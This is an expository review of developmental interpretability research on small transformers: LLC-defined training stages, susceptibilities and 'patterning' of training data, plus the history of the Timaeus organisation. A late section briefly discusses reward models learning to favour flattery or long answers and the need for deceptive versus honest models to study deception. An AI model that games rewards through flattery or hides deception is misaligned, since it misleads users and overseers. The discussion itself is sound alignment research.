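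The two halves of the circuit are less cleanly divided between LM3 and LM4 than they appear in the table. The first-layer heads that attend to the previous token kept developing through both stages. The second-layer heads began to find earlier occurrences of a token during LM4, when in-context learning also improved. The researchers do not know why the LLC fell during LM3, but they suspect that it has to do with interaction between heads.

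By the end of LR1, the regression model predicted values close to zero whatever the examples were. Since the hidden weights are as likely to be negative as positive, zero is the best guess for a model that does not use the examples. During LR2 the model learned to use them, though at first its predictions got worse late in the sequence while improving early on. In LR3 and LR4 it kept improving on typical sequences but became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

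The LLC fell in both of these later stages, and Hoogland and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Many weights shrank to nearly zero in the layer normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal activity. If a weight is exactly zero, any weights that act only through it become irrelevant. For example, if 20 parameters that had each contributed 1/2 to the LLC became irrelevant, the LLC would fall by 10. The weights only came close to zero, however, and the researchers could not say how much of the fall their shrinkage explains. The shrinkage was not the direct result of a penalty on large weights, because the training procedure did not include one.

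The regression model's loss curve clearly shows the stage boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, but not those at 126,000 and 320,000. None of the language model's four boundaries is as clear in its loss curve, although the curve has a bump after the LLC falls. The two curvature measures that the researchers tried on the regression model missed three of its four boundaries. From about step 20,000 to step 40,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising.

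In a one-layer language model, the stages appear to match the changes less neatly. This model also learned which tokens follow which and started to use the positional embedding at step 900. But its LLC curve has an additional boundary at step 400, after which the LLC falls until step 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The two LLC curves alone would not have shown that the one-layer model's second boundary corresponds to the other model's first.

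The researchers chose many of their measurements to suit each model, and most of the stages are long. LR2 lasts 39,000 steps, so some change during it would be expected. One could measure how much better the boundaries are than chance by placing the same number at random and counting how often they coincide with changes in a set of measurements fixed in advance. Hoogland and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. The title of their 2025 version said that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, but they wrote in the text that a causal connection was still to be established. The later title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, no longer makes a causal claim.

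### From phase transitions to stages

In 2023 the founders defined developmental interpretability by phase transitions, but by February 2024 the team was mostly writing about developmental stages. In the toy model of superposition, they could describe each stage as a move from one critical point to another. They conceded that this does not describe the training of a language model, because the loss does not pass through a series of plateaus and its slope never gets close to zero. They expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, with only brief pauses between them.

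A developmental stage is a period of training that researchers mark off by changes in the loss landscape's local geometry and match to a change in behaviour or structure. A stage can be long (LR4 takes up almost two-fifths of its training run), and it need not begin or end abruptly. By this definition, LM5 and LR5 are only candidates, because nobody has found a matching change in behaviour or structure for either.

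Calling these changes "stages" made the claim clearer, because "phase transition" had implied that the posterior was moving between regions, which nobody had shown in a transformer, and that the change was sudden. A stage requires neither, and readers can check the evidence for one without taking a position on how SGD relates to Bayesian learning.

But the claim also became weaker. Any LLC curve that rises, levels off and turns will divide training into periods, so these periods support the claim only if they match changes that researchers can measure in some other way. Stages also fill all of training, so everything a network learns forms in some stage. Dividing training into stages therefore cannot show how much of a network's structure forms in transitions, which the founders had wanted to know.

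The team nevertheless said in 2024 that finding stages in more realistic models confirmed a major prediction of SLT. That goes too far, because SLT's simple picture describes transitions that lower the loss and raise the LLC, whereas the LLC fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. If the loss stays the same, a solution with a lower LLC does have a lower free energy, but then the posterior should have concentrated on that simpler solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues point this out themselves and call a full account of these stages an open problem.

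### Sorting lists

A smaller model makes it easier to see what a falling LLC might mean. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Given an unsorted list and the sorted part so far, the model has to produce the next number. If the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, a head should attend most to 12, the smallest number above 10, and copy it to the output.

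In roughly the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both then levelled off. At this point the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, they came to copy separate ranges. The loss fell further and the LLC fell too, so in this model the later solution was both simpler and more accurate.

The researchers removed weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to check whether it had caused the simplification. The heads still divided up the numbers, though less neatly, and the LLC still fell between about steps 2,000 and 10,000. The LLC also fell slightly in a model with only one head, where no division is possible, so dividing the numbers cannot be the only thing that lowers it.

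The same model developed differently when the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the lists was 2.2 instead of 4.7. The heads first divided up the numbers as before. One head then gradually took over all the copying, and the other came to work against it. Switching off the opposing head at this point did not reduce the model's accuracy, but it made the correct answers slightly less certain. Because the model developed one arrangement and then lost it, Urdshals and Urdshals suspected that the gaps between numbers determine which arrangement survives.

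They tested this by training models on many different data sets. In one series, the average gap stayed close to 5 while the variance of the gaps increased. Up to a variance of 6.8, one head did nearly all the computation and the other was almost inactive. From 7.6 to 10.5, the second head counteracted the copying, and from 10.8 upwards the heads divided the numbers between them. This is good evidence for the programme's practical claim that studying development can suggest what to look for in a finished model. However, the experiment relied on inspecting the heads and did not need the LLC.

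The LLC detected some changes but missed others. In a model with three heads, one head switched to suppressing the other two at about step 5,900. The loss on closely spaced lists fell, but neither the LLC nor the other measures registered the switch. In a model that sorted numbers up to 200, one head came to copy the whole range late in training. The loss fell slightly, but the LLC did not drop.

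### A general solution that gives way

In Hoogland and colleagues' paper, every sequence used to train the regression model had new hidden weights. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the same weights recur across sequences. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 examples. Each set of hidden weights is a "task", and the researchers fixed the number of tasks, M, for each model at a value between 1 and 32,768. They also trained a model with unlimited tasks.

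Two methods make good predictions from such data. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the hidden weights from the examples in the sequence and works for any task. The other method memorises the M tasks and works out which of them best fit the examples. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks but fails on new ones. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a large collection of tasks leaves few gaps between them.

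Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorising solution, those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, the general solution, and those trained on 182 and 256 ended up in between. For models trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the models specialised. A researcher who examined only the finished models would have missed their earlier move towards the general solution.

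Other researchers had already observed this. Carroll and colleagues used the trade-off in the free energy formula to try to explain why a less accurate solution appears first and then disappears. If memorising has a lower loss but a higher LLC, the formula favours ridge regression at first and memorising later.

The switch comes later if the difference in LLC is larger or the difference in loss is smaller. In the example with regions A and B, halving the difference in loss would move the switch from about 31,000 data points to about 67,000. More tasks should therefore delay the switch, because the difference in loss shrinks and memorising more tasks takes a more complex solution. With very few tasks, memorising should have both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the model should memorise from the start.

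The estimates mostly agreed with this account. The LLC of the memorising models rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the LLC of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the indirect route began to appear. This comparison is more informative than a rise in the LLC during one run, because it tests the theory's prediction of which models should pass through the general solution.

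Several gaps remain. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only for fully trained models. Their value for ridge regression comes from models that stayed at that solution, and a model passing through it may be at a different point. Above 32 tasks, the LLC of the memorising models stopped rising, perhaps because those models had not memorised the tasks completely. The theory also implies that every model with a finite number of tasks should eventually leave ridge regression, yet those with enough tasks never did. The researchers suggest that training may have been too short, the network may be too small, or SGD may differ from Bayesian learning here. They use the formula only as a qualitative guide to training.

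### How much depends on the researcher

Hoogland and colleagues say that once they have fixed the settings, a program finds the boundaries between stages without further human judgement. This is their reply to the possible objection that researchers put the boundaries where they already know something happened. They acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for plateaus, and whether one measures the slope against training steps or their logarithm.

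These choices affect some boundaries more than others. A clear peak or trough in the LLC remains one on either time scale, so the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps in the language model are less sensitive to these choices. The boundary at 900 steps is a plateau between two periods in which the LLC rises, and the one at 126,000 in the regression model is a plateau between two in which it falls. Plateaus depend more on the tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues think that their unusually small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens may have made the plateau at 900 more prominent, but this boundary also has the best independent evidence.

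Urdshals and Urdshals, by contrast, drew their boundaries partly by eye, using the LLC, the loss and the patterns in the attention heads. They note that they would have missed the stage in which the heads overlap if they had used only the peaks and troughs, as Hoogland and colleagues did. Two careful teams can therefore divide the same run differently, so the number of stages is meaningful only relative to the procedure used to find them.

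The sampler gives researchers still more choices. Across their models, Urdshals and Urdshals used step sizes from one thousandth to one millionth, and their chains took between 2,000 and 200,000 recorded steps. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, a paper from December 2025, has a similar pattern:

 its five experiments use four different step sizes, the largest 300 times the smallest. That paper gives numerical stability as the reason for the tuning.

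Retuning does less harm when researchers use the same settings for every checkpoint in a run, because an error that affects all the estimates similarly changes the height of the LLC curve but not the position of its peaks. Hoogland and colleagues also found that, within the range they tried, batch size hardly affected the estimates, and that using the same random noise at each checkpoint smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape. Urdshals and Urdshals looked for settings where small adjustments made little difference.

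Comparing the LLC between runs is less reliable than tracking its fall within each run. Urdshals and Urdshals infer that suppressing the copying is a much simpler solution than dividing up the numbers, because the model that suppressed the copying had a considerably lower LLC at the end of training. But the two models learned from different data, and the researchers estimated their LLCs with different step sizes and pulls.

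Random seeds, which determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data, seem to matter less. Hoogland and colleagues trained each of their two main models five times. All five stages of the regression model appeared in every run, as did the first four stages of the language model. The language model's last stage, LM5, split into further stages in three of the five runs. Hoogland and colleagues compared the runs' loss and LLC curves, so the repeats support the division into stages more than the interpretation of each stage. Urdshals and Urdshals tried three seeds for their main model and found only small differences in how the heads divided the numbers, but they did not check the other models systematically.

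### Gradual learning and larger models

The language model spent 33,000 of its 50,000 steps in LM5, where Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change, though their LLC estimates were too noisy late in training to reveal finer divisions. Even LM2, which does have an interpretation, groups together the learning of many separate sequences over 5,600 steps and does not show when or how the model learned any one of them. This is close to the founders' worry that transitions might be too infrequent.

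Hoogland and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC of a whole network. Their answer is to measure smaller parts, such as single attention heads, or to use different kinds of data, but neither would turn a gradual change into a distinct stage.

All of these models are also very small. Hoogland and colleagues present their two models as case studies and do not claim that other transformers go through the same stages. The best reason to expect some of the findings to apply to other transformers is that Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at a similar point in training in models of many sizes. There is no comparable evidence for the other stages.

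In 2025 Timaeus reported that its estimation methods work on models with billions of parameters. This is plausible as a claim about the amount of computation required. Hoogland and colleagues found that the computation needed to estimate the LLC grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the computation needed to find all the curvatures grows with the square of that number. But an estimate can be stable without being accurate, and Lau and colleagues compared estimates with known values only for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters.

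Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD-based estimation has succeeded empirically, but that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges. Without known values to compare with, it is hard to tell whether a chain has run long enough. The paper's algorithm always finds the exact local coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables. The evidence that matches stages to structures also comes from much smaller models than the 2025 claim, which concerns models with billions of parameters. The largest model in the three transformer studies had 3.4 million.

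## Training data as the cause of internal structure

The LLC curve over training can show when a network changed, but not which training examples changed it. Two of the transformer studies had already given reason to look at the data. The gaps between the numbers affected how the work was divided among attention heads in the list-sorting models, and in the regression models the number of tasks affected whether a general solution lasted.

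In February 2025, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues made the relation between training data and internal structure the programme's main subject. They argued in a position paper that alignment depends on understanding how patterns in the data produce structure inside a model, and how that structure determines what the model does in new situations.

### From data to behaviour

To make a model behave well, AI developers train it further on demonstrations of good behaviour, or collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train it to give the kind they prefer. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, most current alignment methods work by changing the training data in this way.

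In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) supports the point with pairs of methods. For example, reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason when the reward comes from a program that checks answers to maths problems, and it is a standard alignment technique when the reward comes from people's preferences. Asked why he put data first, Hoogland answered that one architecture trained on different data sets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

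According to the rest of the argument, the data shape the loss landscape, which in turn shapes the course of learning. Learning then settles on one of the many algorithms that fit the data, and that algorithm determines how the model handles inputs unlike those in training. The S4 correspondence is the proposed match between four kinds of structure: in the data, the landscape, the learning process and the learned algorithm. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take the name from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025).

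Every step is trivially true in a weak sense. For instance, the loss is an average over the data, so changing the data changes the loss landscape. The programme depends on stronger versions of these claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | What is true by definition | What the programme needs | Evidence for the stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to landscape | Different data give a different loss surface | Particular patterns leave marks that researchers can identify | Measured in small language models |
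| Landscape to learning | Gradient descent follows the slope | Learning trades loss against the LLC, as in the free energy formula | Proved for the posterior, assumed for SGD |
| Learning to algorithm | Training ends at some parameter setting | That trade-off predicts which algorithm the network learns | Measured in toy tasks, with exceptions |
| Algorithm to behaviour | The weights fix the output for every input | Researchers can describe the algorithm well enough to predict behaviour on new inputs | Measured in toy tasks, assumed for large models |

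In deep linear networks, researchers can derive part of the chain from training data to internal structure without using the posterior. Saxe and colleagues showed mathematically that such a network first learns the patterns that explain the most variation in its data. Nobody has a comparable derivation for transformers, although small transformers also learn common word pairs before longer sequences and induction.

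### Two rules for the same brackets

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses a task that shows why equal loss is not enough. In the original version of the task, Li and colleagues, including Saphra, trained transformers to judge whether strings of up to 40 brackets are properly nested, meaning that every bracket that opens also closes in the right order. For example, (()()) is properly nested, but ))(( is not, even though it has two brackets of each kind. Li and colleagues left all improperly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets out of the training data.

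A network can then answer every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. On ))((, however, the nesting rule correctly gives "false", while the counting rule gives "true". Li and colleagues found that their trained models fell into two groups, one for each rule.

This supports the position paper's claim that performance on the training data can hide differences that matter later, but it also complicates the claim that data determine structure. Wang and Murfet retrained 100 models on the original data, varying only the random seed and the order of the examples. Most learned to count, but some learned to check the nesting. For this task, the training data made counting more likely but did not guarantee it.

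Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry most about the case in which the intended solution fits the data best, but the model learns a simpler and worse one. The free energy formula shows that this can happen when data are limited. Suppose the intended solution does better on only one example in a million, where it lowers the loss by 1, and suppose its LLC is higher by 1,000. The average difference in loss is then one millionth. If we ignore the terms that don't grow with n, the posterior favours the simpler solution until n / log n reaches 1,000 divided by one millionth, which happens at about 24 billion examples. Situations in which a model ought to behave differently could easily be as rare as one in a million in its training data.

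The calculation concerns the posterior. The paper's evidence that SGD behaves similarly comes from the study of regression models by Carroll and colleagues, in which the models first learned a simpler, general solution and later replaced it with memorisation. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm generalisation, depending on which solution is simpler. It harmed generalisation in the cheese experiment by Elliott and colleagues, because the agent first learned to head for the corner.

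### LLCs for single attention heads

If patterns in data create structures in a network, researchers should be able to match particular patterns with particular parts. Wang and colleagues tried this with the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. They estimated the weight-restricted LLC of each attention head at checkpoints throughout training. They also made estimates for the same network with the loss defined by a different kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the general training text.

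The heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then diverged. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape, and its groups matched the types that researchers had separately assigned based on what each head does. In the second layer, heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower LLCs than heads that had memorised more of the common word sequences. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify what a head does.

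The second layer has two induction heads, and their LLCs were nearly identical at the end of training. When measured on code from GitHub, however, one head's LLC was clearly higher, so Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by switching off each head and examining the predictions that worsened most. As expected, these more often involved punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher LLC on code.

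The match describes the finished head convincingly, but it does not establish that code in the training data caused the specialisation. Wang and colleagues write only that code may have had a significant influence. To test for that influence, they would have to train the same model with less code and see whether the two heads still diverged.

The measurements also led the researchers to a circuit they had not known about, in which heads in both layers cooperate to predict common sequences. They suspected that this cooperation would begin in the third stage, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. As in the earlier studies, they could not guarantee that the estimates were accurate, but they had reason to trust the order of the estimates.

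### Susceptibilities and "spectroscopy"

With these LLCs, a researcher can find a head that specialises in code only if they think to test code. Susceptibilities allow a broader search because they measure how each head responds to a slight increase in the weight of any token in its context. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term from physics, where a material's internal structure can be defined as whatever causes the patterns in its responses to outside disturbances.

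For one head and one token, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss. Cov is the covariance over parameter settings that a program samples near the checkpoint, as it does to estimate the LLC. Researchers do not have to retrain the network, because giving a token more weight shifts the posterior away from settings where its loss is high. The size of the response follows from how φ and ℓ − L vary together before any change in the data.

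As a simplified example, suppose the sampler visits two settings of a head's weights equally often, and the overall loss L is 0.2 higher at the second setting. If a token's loss ℓ is 0.8 higher at the second setting, then ℓ − L is 0.6 higher. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.6 / 4 = 0.03, so the susceptibility is −0.03. If the token's loss is the same at both settings, the susceptibility is +0.01. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that the head supports the prediction of that token, and a positive one as a sign that the head suppresses that prediction.

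They applied this to the same small language model, which has 16 heads, so each token received a list of 16 susceptibilities. They then looked for the main ways these lists vary. One component accounts for about 96 per cent of the variation. The next accounts for only 2.2 per cent, but it separates tokens in repeated phrases from other tokens and contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model. The method thus recovered a circuit from responses to data, though researchers already knew about that circuit.

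*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the method to search more widely. It compares the method with spectroscopy, in which scientists shine light of different frequencies on a material and infer its structure from what it absorbs or emits. The researchers computed susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, for 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 kinds of text. They then used an algorithm to group tokens with similar responses.

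It found 510 groups. Some separated different uses of the same symbol. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different groups from asterisks that mark italics, and opening brackets after function names were in different groups from those in multiple-choice lists. Other groups joined different tokens with the same role, such as the letters h, u and y when each stood for a variable after a multiplication sign. A language model labelled the groups, and the researchers reviewed the labels. For most groups in a random sample of 30, they judged that a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the examples.

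Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with features from sparse autoencoders and found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 groups (50.8 per cent). The comparison is rough because the features came from a different model with 70 million parameters, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the rate. A token can have several active features at once but can belong to only one group.

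They also have a theory of why the groups form. In principle, one can split the full table of which tokens follow which contexts into separate patterns. Gordon and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns, with weights that depend only on how strongly each pattern explains the token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. It is still a hypothesis that the groups correspond to patterns, because the full table is unknown for real text and nobody can calculate its patterns to check them against the 510 groups.

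Gordon and colleagues also recomputed the susceptibilities for the Pythia-14M groups using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens in the same group still tended to be close together, which suggests that the groups are not specific to one small model. But when they searched for groups in the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358, although one would expect a larger model to respond to more patterns. They suggest several reasons for the lower count, including noisier measurements and greater overlap between patterns.

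Later work has extended the range of disturbances. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies networks that learn from physical systems, where researchers can change a control parameter of the system instead of altering the mix of texts.

### When an example matters

A susceptibility describes a model at one checkpoint, but the effect of an example may depend on when the model sees it. In the small linear network, influence had peaked and changed sign as the theory of Lee and colleagues predicts. In their October 2025 paper, they then measured the influence of one kind of token on another in Pythia language models. They used the same sort of covariance as a susceptibility, but with the loss on another token in place of a head's contribution.

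The influence of induction tokens on each other began to change at around step 128, strengthened over the next 30,000 steps, then peaked and fell. Other researchers had found a similar course for the induction circuit in these models. The results for opening and closing brackets and quotation marks were also consistent with the theory. At first, more weight on either kind helped the model predict the other, but it soon made those predictions worse as the model learned to tell the two kinds apart. This change from helping to harming fits the prediction more closely than the induction result does, because a rise that lasts 30,000 steps looks more like a long stage than a sudden transition.

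An intervention provides better evidence that timing matters. In a small language model, Lee and colleagues gave induction patterns more weight either before the induction circuit began to form or as it began to form. The later intervention sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more. Lee and colleagues also warn that adding up an example's influence over a whole training run can mislead, because early help and later harm may cancel out.

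### From reading structure to writing it

In the position paper, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues described interpretability as learning to read and called for a matching skill of learning to write, which they named patterning. Patterning means choosing training data so that a desired structure forms in the model. Eleven months later, Wang and Murfet proposed doing this by inverting the susceptibility calculation.

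The researchers start by deciding which internal quantities they want to change, for example how much each attention head contributes to the loss. They estimate how every quantity responds to more of each kind of data and arrange the results in a matrix χ. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in the data and dμ the resulting changes inside the model. The researchers then choose the dμ they want and solve for the data:

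dh = χ† dμ

χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, a standard operation that gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target. If no change produces the target exactly, it gives one that comes as close as possible. Finally, the researchers train a network on the altered data and check whether the structure has changed as intended.

Suppose one head's response to more computer code is 2, another's response to more poetry is 0.1, and there are no other effects. Raising the first head's quantity by 1 takes half a unit of code, while raising the second's by 1 takes ten units of poetry. The equations hold only for small changes, so the poetry plan is much less reliable. Reweighting the data cannot change a quantity that no available data affect.

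#### Speeding up and blocking a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit. One component of the susceptibilities already linked this circuit to repeated phrases, so they followed the formula and changed the weight in the loss of tokens with strong values on that component. They multiplied this weight by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting.

Induction heads hardly formed with a weight of 0, but formed sooner and more strongly with weights of 2 and 4. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

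The effect is clear, but much of it is unsurprising. A network that is not rewarded for predicting repeated phrases is unlikely to develop a circuit for them, and a researcher who knew about induction could have picked out repeated phrases without computing susceptibilities. The experiment did not compare the method with this kind of informed guess, so it shows that the method can find relevant data but not that it works better than guessing.

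The change also had side effects. In the runs where the researchers compared loss on the original data, the model with unchanged weights had the lowest loss, and blocking the circuit raised the loss most. Blocking it also changed the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

#### Choosing between the bracket rules

The bracket task was harder because the researchers wanted to influence which of two algorithms a network learns, a counting rule or a nesting rule. Both rules have zero training loss, so only their LLCs differ in the free energy formula. If a change in the data raises the counting rule's LLC, the posterior should move towards the nesting rule, and vice versa.

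Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training strings affected models that had learned each rule. Strings they called "almost nested", which are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets, raised the LLC mainly for models that check nesting. For the counting rule, they chose "almost equal" strings, in which the numbers of the two kinds of bracket differ by two. They generated thousands more strings of both types, made two new training sets, and trained 100 models on each.

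| Training set | Predicted effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on strings like ))(( |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher LLC for the nesting rule | Rose for the nesting rule, as predicted | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Higher LLC for the counting rule | Fell for both rules, and most for the nesting rule | 0.497 |

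The "almost nested" strings worked as intended, and all 100 models learned to count. Changing the training set gave a lot of control over how the models handle new cases, even though no string in the new set showed which rule was correct.

The attempt to favour nesting only partly succeeded. Average accuracy rose from 0.310 to 0.497, so many models still did not learn the better rule. The added strings were expected to help by making counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for an equation that describes small changes. They attribute the weaker effect to "almost equal" strings being more common in the original data.

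The researchers also used their own judgement to select the data. The strings with the most extreme values in favour of nesting were properly nested, but the researchers could not see what else they had in common. They used the "almost equal" strings instead because these had nearly as strong an effect and were easier to describe. To guide the selection, they also used the difference between a string's effects on the two rules, which was simpler than the full formula. The experiment therefore tested the general approach more than the exact solution for dh.

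*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities are computed from parameter settings sampled around a checkpoint, not from what the network does when training continues. Wang and Murfet partly address this by training new models, and they regard the results as further evidence that SGD moves toward regions of higher posterior probability. But because they trained these models from scratch, the experiments don't show how well a susceptibility predicts the next stage of an existing run.

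### Patterning as an alignment method

Researchers hope to make harmful solutions more complex than good ones, so that training settles on the good ones. Wang and Murfet give the example of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model may learn to prefer long answers or flattery because a rule like "longer is better" is simpler than a careful judgement of quality. If researchers could find the examples that raise the LLC of the crude rule, they could give those examples more weight. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) takes up this problem and defines a susceptibility for each preference example (a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one).

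To use the method as in the bracket experiment, developers would need models that have already learned each solution, because the susceptibilities are measured in those models. This seems feasible for length bias. For deception, they would need a deceptive model and an honest one that behave alike in training. They would also need a way to tell the two apart, which is much of the problem they hoped to solve. Wang and Murfet suggest collecting known cases of misalignment and recording how the misaligned models respond to data, which would help only if new failures resemble the known ones internally.

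Developers must also decide what structure they want. One example target is a model with no component that responds to patterns of deception in the data, but such a model might also fail to detect attempts to deceive it. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that specifying the right structure is difficult, though they think it may be easier than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. They describe all of these uses for alignment as prospective.

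#### Cost at larger scale

The induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Most of this computation was used to measure susceptibilities for a large share of the training tokens. Mapping a single checkpoint's responses took only about three times as much computation as training.

Wang and Murfet expect these ratios to improve for larger models. Training compute grows with the square of model size, because developers also use more data for larger models. The compute needed to measure one checkpoint grows only in proportion to model size if the number of components stays fixed. On those assumptions, the compute needed to make the map, relative to training, would be 1,000 times smaller for a model 1,000 times larger.

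This argument also assumes that the number of measured tokens stays the same. If developers want a separate weight for every training token, the number of measurements grows with the training set, and the advantage disappears. The method could then still require hundreds of times as much compute as training, which would be impractical for any developer of a large model. The researchers propose several ways around this, such as training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or changing the data only during short critical periods. Lee and colleagues' finding that well-timed interventions work better gives some support to the second idea.

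Patterning assumes that developers choose the data, but in reinforcement learning an agent's actions partly determine what it learns from next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a further challenge for the whole approach. A small change to the data early on could lead the agent to different experiences later, making the effects of that change harder to calculate in advance.

#### Whether others accept the premise

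Research that does not rely on SLT has also found that data affect internal structure. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests how easily interpretability methods reveal a quirk that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Changing how the training data were generated could make the quirk much easier or harder to find, even when the quirk, its strength and the training method stayed the same. The study trained only a limited number of such models, but it is a useful warning that two models can show the same behaviour to the same degree while differing internally.

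*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) also argues for studying training instead of only finished models. It cites experiments in which the mix of simple and complex sentences determined whether a language model learned grammatical rules or superficial shortcuts. It suggests that if a model starts to memorise private information, developers could change the data before the behaviour becomes fixed. Patterning has a similar aim, but developers could also adjust the data by trial and error while watching the model's behaviour. The case for susceptibilities therefore depends on whether they help developers find better changes to the data than simpler methods do.

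More generally, Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also report calls for interpretability research to make reproducible and falsifiable claims. Patterning has a strength by that standard, because researchers can test its predictions by retraining a model, and one of its predictions about the LLC did turn out to be wrong.

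The same methods could also make models more capable. Under the heading "Alignment ⊆ Capabilities", the *slt for ai safety* posts state that in 2025 the methods for alignment and capabilities differed essentially only in the choice of data. If that is right, a better way to choose data serves both purposes. The induction experiment is an example, because the circuit that Wang and Murfet accelerated contributes to in-context learning. Their altered models did not perform better overall, so the experiment gives no evidence of an immediate gain. But the mathematics gives safety no advantage, and a developer who could reliably grow a chosen structure would have a strong commercial reason to use the technique for new skills.

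Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections to the agenda as a whole, one of which is that understanding may be out of reach and effort would be better spent on safeguards and policy. They admit that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable, but point out that scientists once thought the same about the interior of stars. They also rely on the progress of sparse autoencoders, which is evidence that researchers can find readable features, but not that they can predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

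The other objection is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for making models more capable. Proponents answer with the history of steam engines, which they say engineers improved by tinkering until higher pressures caused fatal explosions and made a theory of heat necessary for safety. In his talk, Hoogland describes an explosion at Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people and led to a parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry recommended stronger iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and by his account the theory began to emerge two to five decades later. The example supports long-term research into theory, but it also shows that engineers had useful safety measures well before the theory existed.

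## The organisations and their changing goals, 2023 to 2026

Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023, having planned it since June. It had four people and $145,000 to pursue this kind of theory. Nearly all the money came from a grant through Manifund. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was one of the main donors and advised the organisation. The founders named it after a dialogue in which Plato matches the elements of the physical world with the regular solids. They conceded that Plato was wrong about this, but saw in it the beginnings of the idea that mathematics is surprisingly good at explaining nature.

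### Timaeus and the Melbourne group

Murfet had set the research agenda that Timaeus took up, but he stayed at the University of Melbourne, where he led a research group. That group and independent researchers did much of the early work. Timaeus noted in its first progress report, published in February 2024, that two of the papers it listed had been mostly or entirely finished before the organisation existed.

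Liam Carroll, who wrote the introductory posts on SLT that Skalse criticised, is an example of how people moved through this network. He completed a master's thesis under Murfet in 2021 on phase transitions in neural networks, then worked on developmental interpretability as an independent researcher with a grant. According to his staff profile at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, he now uses SLT to build tools for AI safety assurance.

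By February 2024, Timaeus had six people and enough money to last until October. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and was short of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. For 2025, Timaeus reported a team of eight, soon to be as many as 12, and about $2.5 million in funding, some 17 times its first budget.

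Murfet gave up a tenured post to join Timaeus in early 2025. He and Hoogland mentor new researchers in the MATS programme, and on its page *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* he writes that he left academia to direct research at Timaeus. The organisation had been looking for a senior researcher of this kind.

### Bringing in other researchers

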